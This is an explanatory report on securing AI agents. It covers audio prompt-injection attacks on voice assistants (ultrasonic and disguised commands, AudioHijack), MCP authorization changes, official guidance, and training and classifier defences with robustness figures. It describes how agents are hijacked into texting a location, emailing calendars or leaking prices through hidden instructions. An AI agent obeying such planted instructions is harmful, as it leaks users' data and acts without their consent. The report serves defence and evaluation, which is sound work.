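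The attack usually ruined the user's task, which would give many victims a reason to be suspicious. But under attack, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rates on the user's task and the attacker's add up to 110%, so it must have done both in at least 10% of runs. For one of the inaudible methods, the two rates were 86.5% and 51%, so both tasks were done in at least 37.5% of runs. In those runs, the user would have got the expected answer and had little reason to look further.

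The researchers warn that a tool call recorded in a sandbox doesn't prove that a deployed product would carry out the same action. A real phone may not offer the tool, or may require the user's approval first. They used another model, Qwen-Max, to help judge the results, and acknowledge that its judgements may be biased.

### From the sandbox to a phone

The main experiment mixed the voices digitally, so it left out echoes, distance and the quirks of real microphones. In a physical test at half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker pointing straight at the device to 28% with it turned 90 degrees away. Inaudible attacks also became noticeably less effective with distance. Attacks using speech in a foreign language were more effective at a distance, succeeding in 10 of 12 reported cases at two to five metres. One model failed at three metres but succeeded at four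 and five, so these cases are weak evidence of the exact range.

The attack's success rate stayed level or rose as the two voices overlapped more, so it didn't need a gap in the user's speech. Greater overlap did interfere with the user's own task, which was often completed less than 20% of the time when the attack covered more than three quarters of the request.

Liu and colleagues then tested a phone with Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, which can operate other apps. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory each asked it about the weather and a travel route 30 times, without knowing when an attack would come. The inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them, but participants often noticed the distorted sounds. When a command was disguised with a dialect or by similar means, they might hear a voice but not understand the command.

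All the volunteers were between 20 and 40 and had passed a hearing test. Older people tend to hear high-pitched sounds less well, so they might notice even less. But people who speak the foreign language used to hide an instruction can understand it.

In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location through a map app and texted the link to the attacker. This goes further than the sandbox tests because a commercial product completed the attack, but it is a single case. The inaudible tests used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which would be awkward to carry in public. The researchers reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, but don't say that either team confirmed or fixed the problem.

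A user who hears something odd still has to stop the agent in time. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that stopping an agent's speech and cancelling an action it has prepared are separate decisions. Interrupting the agent may therefore silence it without cancelling the text message.

### What changed after DolphinAttack

In one of the two inaudible methods, a loudspeaker plays ultrasound that carries a spoken command. People can't hear it, but the microphone's circuits distort it in a way that recreates the speech inside the device. *DolphinAttack* (2017) used this method to send commands to seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 platforms. The researchers started FaceTime on iPhones, played music on an Amazon Echo and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The attack worked from up to about 175 cm away, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking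 Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023).

Earlier voice assistants could also act on an attacker's words, but they mostly matched speech to a fixed set of commands, and the attacker often had to wake the assistant first. Liu and colleagues add that earlier attacks usually assumed a quiet room, because the user's speech could spoil the prepared signal. In their attack, the user has already started the conversation, so the attacker doesn't have to wake the assistant. The model can also interpret an instruction it has never encountered, in a language the user doesn't know, and work out which tools to combine. For example, finding a location and texting it to a stranger takes two apps, and the attacker didn't have to know how either worked.

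Manufacturers can build hardware that detects ultrasound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, which detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy by measuring how quickly the sound fades, since ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. That wouldn't help against commands spoken in a foreign language or a dialect, which are ordinary audible speech.

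### Attacks inside a recording

An attacker who can't get near the user can tamper with a recording that the user will give to the agent, such as a podcast or a meeting. Bagdasaryan and others showed in 2023 that altered sounds could plant instructions in a model's output, but they tested only two models and people could hear the alterations. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more effective version, AudioHijack.

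It applies the method behind optimised pixel changes to sound. The attacker chooses a response, such as a call to an email tool, and looks for an altered recording *x′* that, in simplified form, minimises

average over *c* of *L*(*M*(*x′*, *c*), *r*)

while still sounding like the original. *M* is the model, *c* is a user's request, *r* is the chosen response, and *L* measures how far the model is from producing *r*. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the calculation averages over many possible requests. AudioHijack also pushes the model to pay more attention to the recording than to the user, and shapes the changes to sound like the natural echo of a room.

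AudioHijack requires the model's weights. It achieved average success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 open models, tested with requests not used in the calculation. Three of the models could call tools. The hardest task was to list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker, which worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

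Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI and got them to misuse tools in 41% to 65% of trials. These rates make the attack look more general than it is, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a local model. Two of the agents were commercial versions of those models, and the third shared its audio-processing component with one of them. The researchers say the attack still transfers poorly between model families. They also sent the recordings directly to the agents as data, so the tests don't show whether the changes would survive being played through a loudspeaker.

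The two attacks therefore suit different attackers. Liu and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker's equipment usually has to be within a few metres of the victim. AudioHijack requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one, but a single altered recording could reach anyone who downloads it.

Simple defences did little against AudioHijack. A warning in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. A detector that checked for unusual attention to the recording caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker manipulated the model's attention less strongly. This detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, as does MindGuard, the detector for poisoned tool descriptions.

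### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence against overlapping speech called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It processes the audio before the agent acts on it:

1. A program separates the recording into two tracks, the dominant voice and whatever else is there. If the second track is almost silent, CADV ignores it.
2. Another program turns each track into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, and compares the two lists.
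3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track to check whether it contains a meaningful instruction or just laughter and noise.

CADV blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it also works for guests. Without that sample, though, it has to treat the dominant voice as the user's.

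The researchers report detection accuracy of up to 96%. Averaged over all ten methods, CADV reduced the attack success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%, with large differences between them:

| Method | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency speech | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Speech broken into pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.55% | 33.95% |

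The paper lists DolphinAttack among the methods that CADV detects especially well. This seems to conflict with the last row. If CADV blocks everything it detects, it must have missed at least a third of those attacks.

False alarms depend on how many people are talking. CADV wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with background noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park. The rate rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where the second voice is usually a colleague's. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such requests, but admit that this makes the agent less convenient.

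They also acknowledge that CADV is less reliable when the attacker replays or clones the user's voice. Its design implies further limits. A recording altered by AudioHijack may contain no second speaker to separate. A recorded interview normally has two voices, and if the user typed the request, there is no live voice to compare them with. CADV also has nothing to separate if the attacker waits until the user has finished speaking.

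Checking the speaker's voice does not help if the speech recogniser is compromised. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers tampered with two speech models so that they added a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. All four agents tested made harmful transfers, although the only voice in the audio belonged to the genuine speaker.

### Recognising a voice and deciding what it may do

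On a personal phone, speaker verification could fill some of these gaps. It compares a voice with a stored sample of the owner's, so it could reject a stranger who speaks alone. But replayed and cloned voices can fool it, and many devices have more than one legitimate user.

Most audio models make little use of this kind of information by themselves. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, tested six models with 400 commands from a simulated bystander. The device's wearer spoke first, then a different, more distant voice gave the command without disguise. The models should have stayed silent, but the best did so only 14% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, did so 7% of the time. An attacker may therefore not need to hide the instruction if the user has left the room.

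After the researchers trained one model on such examples, it ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands (91.3%) and still obeyed every nearby command from the wearer. Much of this success came from recognising distance. When the bystander sounded as close as the wearer, the model ignored only 35% to 50% of the commands, so a stranger at the same table would still have had a good chance of being obeyed.

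An agent that recognized every speaker perfectly would still need to know what each one may ask for. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) express this as a rule, *P*(*s*, *d*, *u*, *c*), which allows or refuses a request based on who spoke (*s*), whom they were addressing (*d*), what they want done (*u*) and the context (*c*). Speaker verification establishes only who spoke. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on this with conversations in which one person asks for an action that another person controls. The agent has to carry it out, refuse or check, depending on what the second person has said.

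Suppose a real customer calls a bank's phone line and tries to talk the agent that answers into reading out somebody else's balance. CADV would find one consistent speaker, and speaker verification would correctly confirm the customer's identity. The bank can still stop the attack if the tool that looks up balances accepts only that customer's account, whatever the caller says to the model.

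## Changes to the protocol and official security guidance

A bank's balance tool can block access to another customer's account only if it can identify the customer the agent is working for. A remote MCP server usually identifies the customer from an access token, a string the client sends with each request to prove what a user has allowed it to do. MCP launched without rules for tokens, and its maintainers have added or tightened rules in all four revisions since, most recently on 28 July 2026.

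### From no rules to OAuth

Dhamsania traces the rules through the official changelogs:

| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None. Developers decided whether and how to check callers |
| March 2025 | A framework that uses OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must ask for a token for one particular server |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves, through a file at a web address |
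| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered them |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes the whole authorization framework optional. The detailed requirements apply only to servers that choose to use it, which helps explain why so many exposed servers do not check who is connecting. Stdio servers should not use the framework and should take their credentials from the user's machine instead.

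### How a client gets a token

Suppose a developer connects a coding assistant to their company's document server for the first time. With the current rules, this happens:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a file about itself.
2. The file names the authorization server, which is the service that logs users in and issues tokens. The client fetches that service's details and records its name.
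3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with the web address of a file that describes the client.
4. The client makes up a secret and calculates a hash of it. It opens the login page in the user's browser and sends along the hash and the document server's address.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a code back to the client through the browser, ideally with its own name.
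6. The client compares this name with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the original secret for a token.
7. The client sends the token with every request, and the document server checks it each time.

The secret protects the code because someone who intercepts the code in the browser has seen only the secret's hash, and can't work out the secret from it.

The name comparison in step 6 is new in July 2026. It prevents a mix-up attack, in which the client uses two authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. When the client starts a login at the attacker's server, the attacker redirects the browser to the legitimate one. The user logs in there, but the client is still set to use the attacker's server, so it sends the legitimate server's code to the attacker. If the legitimate server includes its name in its response, the client detects the mismatch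 and stops.

However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their names in replies. If the legitimate server omits its name, the client rejects the reply only if the server it chose had advertised that it would include one. In a mix-up attack, the client has chosen the attacker's server, which would not advertise this. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

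### Why a token names its server

A company might use the same authorization server for its payroll server and its lunch-menu server. An attacker who breaks into the lunch-menu server can collect the tokens that employees' clients send it. If a token identifies only the employee, the attacker can present it to the payroll server and read that employee's salary. If the token also names the lunch-menu server, the payroll server can refuse it.

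When requesting a token, the client names the MCP server it wants to use, the authorization server ties the token to that name, and the MCP server checks that the token was issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the first and third steps but acknowledges that not every authorization server supports the second.

The name doesn't stop someone who steals a payroll token from using it at the payroll server. The specification therefore recommends tokens that expire quickly.

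### Why a server may not pass the token on

Many MCP servers rely on another service. For example, a calendar server receives a call from the agent and then sends its own request to the company that stores the calendar. The easiest way to build this is to forward the client's token, but the specification forbids that and requires the MCP server to get a separate token for the calendar company.

If an MCP server accepts any token and forwards it, a thief can send it a calendar token stolen from another application. The calendar company then receives the request from a server it knows and may trust more than a stranger's computer, and its logs show the server as the sender. The thief is using the server's position without any right to it, which makes the server a confused deputy.

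A server can also become a confused deputy if it uses one fixed identity at the calendar company for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the calendar company may not ask again. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server, get the user to open a login link, and receive access without the user's consent. The MCP server therefore has to ask the user to approve each newly registered client before it forwards the login.

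None of these rules would have stopped the leak through a public GitHub issue, because the confused deputy in that attack was the agent itself, which used the right user's token at the right server.

### From sessions to handles

Before July 2026, an HTTP server could give each client a session ID to send with every request. The server used the ID to keep track of information between calls, such as which browser window the agent had opened. An attacker who stole the ID might be able to take over the session.

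The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions first. The maintainers removed them mainly to make services easier to scale. A busy service runs on many machines, and with sessions, either a client's requests had to keep reaching the same machine or the machines had to share a store of sessions. Now any machine can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes another problem with sessions, which was that two conversations could end up sharing one server's memory, so that instructions in one influenced the other.

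A server that still needs to remember something now returns a handle, as Alexander (2026) proposed in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. For example, a tool that opens a browser might return `browser-abc123`, and the model includes it in later calls. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

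Critics object to this visibility. Pik (2026) points out in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that the model never saw a session ID, while a handle can end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert a handle can exploit it.

That is true only if the server checks nothing else. If it also checks that the handle belongs to the user named in the token, a stranger who finds the handle can't use it. Long random handles, like the 128-bit ones in an Agentic AI Foundation example, prevent guessing but don't protect against leaks. The ownership check wouldn't stop planted instructions from directing the user's own agent to use another of the user's handles, because the token and the handle would both be valid.

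The new design has a similar weakness when a tool must ask the user a question partway through a call. The server sends the question with a record of the unfinished task, and the client sends back the answer and the record. If the server trusts the returned record without checking it, an attacker could change the recipient of a payment by editing the record between the two steps. The server can prevent this by signing the record. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri write in *The New MCP Specification* that the protocol's specification warns developers to check the record but doesn't set a standard method.

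Some of the changes clearly help. Servers used to be able to send a client requests at any time. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that they can now do so only while handling a request from that client. A malicious server therefore has to wait for the agent to call it, although it can write its tool description to encourage calls.

Other changes help only if the server cooperates. Each HTTP request now names its tool in a header, so a gateway can block a dangerous tool without reading the whole message. Zavodchik and colleagues note that an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message. The revision defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to check for them. Servers are also no longer supposed to vary their tool lists between connections. The operator of Deadbugz, whose server changed its tool descriptions after three calls, could ignore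 that rule.

### Interfaces that servers supply

MCP Apps, now an official extension, lets a server send an interactive page, such as a form or a dashboard, that the host displays in its own window. The host has to run the page in a sandboxed frame, which keeps the page's code away from the rest of the application but doesn't restrict what the page shows. In one of Pik's examples, the page imitates a code editor's sign-in box, and a developer types a password into it.

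Pages from a legitimate server can be dangerous too. If the server stores text from one user and shows it to another without removing any code in it, a script from the first user can run in the second user's frame. Zavodchik and colleagues explain that the script could read the data in the frame, send it to the attacker, or display a fake request for more. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, has affected websites for decades.

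These attacks deceive the user rather than the model, so training the model better wouldn't prevent them. A host could label each frame with the server's name and tell users never to enter passwords in it. MCP Apps is optional for servers, and neither article reports a real attack that used it.

### Have security duties moved to developers?

Zavodchik and colleagues, of the security company Akamai, overstate the change when they argue that the revision leaves building critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that servers never had to issue session IDs. Even before the revision, developers either had to protect the session IDs they issued or had built something else.

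The authorization rules have become stricter and leave less to developers. But a server can still have no authorization, so Zavodchik and colleagues overstate the change when they write that the update forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1.

The maintainers have deprecated roots, a feature that tells a server which folders it should work in, but have not yet removed it. Pik's strongest claim is that roots no longer exist and that the protocol has therefore lost its barrier around the user's files. Roots were never much of a barrier, because the client only told the server which folders to use, and a careless or malicious server could ignore it. Only the operating system or a sandbox can enforce such a limit. Pik's employer, Backslash, sells software that monitors developers' machines, and her article concludes that only such software can detect the new risks. That is wrong for remote servers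 at least, because a handle travels in an ordinary tool call that a gateway can read.

SecurityWeek makes a narrower criticism that seems right to me, that the protocol itself has not become more vulnerable but the servers people build on it can go wrong in more places. Developers now have to check who owns a handle, protect the record of an unfinished task and clean the text on their pages. Many will probably skip at least one of these. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), which examines MCP libraries in several programming languages, gives some reason for this pessimism. It argues that the specification's many optional clauses led to libraries that developers can easily misuse, allowing attacks such as silent prompt injection.

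### What is required, optional and deprecated

| Status in July 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required if a server uses the authorization framework | The server refuses tokens meant for others and never forwards a client's token. The client names the server it wants and checks the login service's name if it receives one |
| Recommended | Authorization servers include their names and issue short-lived tokens |
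| Optional | Authorization itself, MCP Apps, and the extension for long-running tasks |
| Deprecated | Sampling, roots, the logging feature, and the older method of registering clients automatically |
| Removed | Sessions and the opening handshake |

Sampling is the most important deprecated feature for security because it lets a server send text directly to the user's model. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that, with sampling, the server's developer also doesn't need an account with a model provider.

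Sampling still works as before on connections that use an older version of the Model Context Protocol. On the new version, a server can no longer send a separate sampling request but can include one in its reply to a call, according to the documentation of the protocol's official Python library. The maintainers proposed deprecating all three features, citing low adoption, and can remove sampling from the first revision published on or after 28 July 2027. Servers that relied on sampling will need their own keys for a model provider, and each key is another credential that can leak.

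### The NSA's diagnosis and advice

The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a protocol that spread faster than its security model developed. Its eight areas of concern include these three:

- **Access control is optional.** Many servers have no authentication. Those that do often fail to distinguish between permission to read data and permission to change or delete it.
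- **Approval is weak.** A server that the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without asking again.
- **Logs are poor.** Many servers record nothing, or too little to reconstruct an attack.

The agency recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, should be kept separate from tools for health or financial records, which need explicit access controls. It also recommends keeping private data on local servers where possible and filtering outgoing connections to allow only specific addresses.

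Strict separation would have stopped the leak through a public GitHub issue, since the agent could not have used a public issue and private repositories in the same task. The NSA discusses this case but blames the server's broad permissions, which it says let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private files. In the demonstration, the tools were neither malicious nor compromised, and the instructions came from text written by a stranger. A reader who relied on the NSA's account might check only whether a server is trustworthy.

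The guidance also recommends sandboxing each tool, checking its inputs, and treating its output as untrusted when another tool receives it. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of their servers, install security fixes, and regularly scan their networks for unapproved servers. The NSA also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to messages to prevent anyone from altering them or resending old ones.

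The NSA based its guidance on the November 2025 specification. The July revision ended protocol session theft, one of the agency's concerns, but left authorization optional and did not add signed messages.

### Keeping an audit log

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. For the GitHub attack, such a log would record that the agent fetched the issues, read private files and opened a pull request, all in the user's name. It would not show which text had caused the later calls. But if investigators still had a copy of the issue, they could use the hash to confirm that the agent had read that version.

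A single call may leave records in the host, the MCP server and the service behind it. The July revision standardises the names of the fields that carry a tracking number through all three. According to PPC Land, this lets a monitoring system show the call's whole path in one place. The servers and hosts still have to create and keep the records.

Without sessions, some logs are harder to read. Developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had used session IDs to tell which client made which call. Under the new rules, clients should send their names with each request, but a client can send any name. An audit log should therefore record the user from the verified token. A log of exact arguments may also contain passwords and private text, so it needs its own protection.

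Servers used the protocol's deprecated logging feature to send status messages to clients, so its removal won't prevent anyone from keeping an audit log.

### OWASP's list of ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, has a similar list for MCP, called the MCP Top 10. It first released the list as a beta draft, so the categories and their order may change. According to Dhamsania, the draft ranks the mishandling of tokens and other secrets first.

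OWASP's list and the NSA guidance overlap a great deal. Dhamsania reports that only two of OWASP's ten categories concern the text an agent reads, while the other eight concern things like credentials and permissions. This count comes from a security company's comparison of the two documents, not from the NSA. It is little help in deciding how to divide a security budget, because the attacks through the GitHub issue, images and sound all depend on what the agent reads or hears and would mostly fall into those two categories.

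### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, propose an extension called AttestMCP that would put some of this advice into the protocol. Unlike signed tool definitions, it protects every message:

1. An authority, such as the company that makes the host, gives each server a certificate that lists what the server may do. If the list doesn't include sampling, the client rejects the server's sampling requests.
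2. The server adds a code to each message, calculated from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches.
3. Each message also contains the time and a random number. The client rejects messages older than 30 seconds and numbers it has already seen.
4. The client labels sampling requests with the server they came from.
5. The user has to approve any flow of data from one server to another.

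The researchers tested this on 847 attack scenarios, of which 710 came from two existing benchmarks. They used five MCP servers and three models that were old by 2026: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they ran the scenarios with the same tools connected directly, without MCP.

| Attack | Without MCP | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
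| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server's output misuses another server | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check a certificate for the first time, and 2.4 milliseconds after that. Both delays are far shorter than the time a model takes to answer.

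The overall rates are slightly inconsistent with the rows above them. Any mix of the four attacks that averages 52.8% without AttestMCP would average at least 13.8% with it, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.

A larger doubt concerns the third row. In a separate test of attacks between servers, Maloyan and Namiot compared three policies:

| Policy for data between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
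|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block everything | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, but its 8.7% attack success rate in the main results is identical to the rate for blocking everything. If the main test did block everything, AttestMCP also stopped agents from completing about a third of the tasks they would otherwise have completed, and the overall attack success rate under the default policy would be higher than 12.4%.

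The researchers also assumed that users read each approval request carefully, and they did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. They did not report how much the certificates and message codes contribute without the restrictions on data between servers.

The same paper is probably the source of the 78.3% success rate with five servers that Dhamsania attributes to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. Maloyan and Namiot report exactly that rate for five servers, one of which the attacker already controls, so the figure does not measure the risk of connecting five honest servers.

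### A genuine message with a malicious document

Suppose a company's document server follows every rule. It accepts only tokens that name it as the recipient, has a valid certificate and adds a correct code to each message. A supplier uploads a contract with a hidden paragraph telling AI assistants to search for other suppliers' prices and add them to a shared comment. An employee then asks an AI agent to summarise the contract.

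The agent's client presents the employee's token, and the server correctly confirms that the employee may read the document. The server sends the contract, and the client correctly confirms that the message came from this server unchanged. The supplier's paragraph is part of that message, so the check guarantees that it reaches the model exactly as the supplier wrote it. If the same server also holds the prices and the comments, no data has to pass between servers, so AttestMCP would not require the employee's approval.

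Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded to instructions in legitimately retrieved content like this, and they don't think a protocol can solve the problem. The certificate and the code establish who sent the contract, but the client would need another way to check whether it is safe for a model to read.

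## Training models and filtering inputs against injection

Developers try to stop models from obeying text like the supplier's hidden paragraph by training them not to follow instructions just because they appear in a document. They also add a classifier, a separate model that checks what the agent reads or what it is about to do. Both methods improved a lot in 2026, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail.

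### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt comes first, then the user's message, and text from a tool counts only as information. In outline, the training works like this:

1. The developer builds a practice task. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox.
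2. The model attempts the task.
3. A grader checks whether the model wrote the summary and ignored the planted instruction.
4. The training process adjusts the model's weights to make good attempts more likely.

A model trained to ignore every instruction in a document couldn't follow the steps in a README when a user asks it to set up a software project. Models therefore have to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

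The markers around a tool's output are not enough to prevent injection, because an attacker can imitate the developer's style inside that output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such imitations in most of their attacks on StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacks worked in every case they tested.

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red learns to write injections that work, while the defending model learns to resist them and still complete legitimate tasks. The defending model therefore trains on new attacks instead of a fixed list. GPT-Red is also a strong attacker in situations it did not train on. OpenAI reports that, in a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

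### Screening what the agent reads and does

A classifier can check text before the agent's model receives it. Developers typically train a small language model for this on harmless texts and known attacks. The classifier then scores each new text, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. It can learn the phrases and tricks that attacks have in common. But it often doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't distinguish a malicious instruction to delete a file from one that is part of the user's task.

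A classifier can instead check the tool call the agent proposes. If the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to email a stranger, the mismatch is suspicious however the attacker hid the instruction. This check works less well when the malicious call looks like part of the user's task, as when a coding agent reads one more configuration file.

Either classifier, like filters for images and sound, involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents and one contains an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will probably catch the attack, but it will also block about 100 harmless documents. Raising the threshold for flagging a document reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

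A classifier can still make a large difference. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
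| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped. With the improved ones, the small Haiku model did better than the much more capable Opus did without any.

### The system cards of September 2026

AI companies publish most of their robustness figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% against direct prompt injection.

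Astra trained against GPT-Red, and these tests use GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the improvement may come from learning that one model's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also notes that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

Another experiment in the same card shows how much results depend on the test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of samples, although it had resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's attacks. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not a typical rate either.

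Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, says more simply that the model is more resistant. The attack success rates for Opus 5, released in July, are therefore a rough upper limit for Opus 5.5 on the same tests.

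According to the card, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some situations. In coding and computer-use tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Resisting planted text and refusing harmful requests are different abilities, and an attacker who has taken over a user's account only needs to overcome the refusals.

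### Coding, browsing and computer use

A single score for a model can hide large differences between the kinds of work it does. Anthropic has published separate results, which VentureBeat and The Decoder, a news site, have reported:

| Model and task | What the rate counts | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | Success within 200 attempts | 0% | not needed |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | not given here |
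| Opus 4.6, computer use | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | Success across 129 scenarios | not given here | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it used a graphical interface. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

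In the browser tests, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5. The increase is more likely due to Anthropic making the attacks stronger than to the model getting worse. On the newer test, according to VentureBeat, the rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 environments.

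The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks on Opus 5, but that result applies to Anthropic's own software. A developer who connects the same model to a different browser tool may not get the same protection.

### An outside benchmark

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it has turned some of the successful attacks into a benchmark. It covers coding, tool use and computer use. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it, which makes it the closest thing to a shared test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

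| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

The two figures for Sol show that the companies didn't run the same test, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra's rate were lower than Sol's by the same proportion on Anthropic's version, it would be about 6%, but that is only a guess. OpenAI also says its Astra result came from a version with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

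The models' ranking can also change between tests. On OpenAI's own test, Sol failed slightly more often than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, but Schneier's post says Sol was the most robust of the three on Gray Swan's test.

Gray Swan is not wholly independent of the companies it tests. A paper on one of its competitions, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American government institutes that test AI systems. The benchmark's average also hides differences between kinds of work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, came close to Anthropic's larger models in other tests but did worse on Gray Swan's. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

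### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so none of them were adapted to Astra. Real attackers can study the model and adjust, so a defence that blocks every attack in the benchmark may still fail against a new one.

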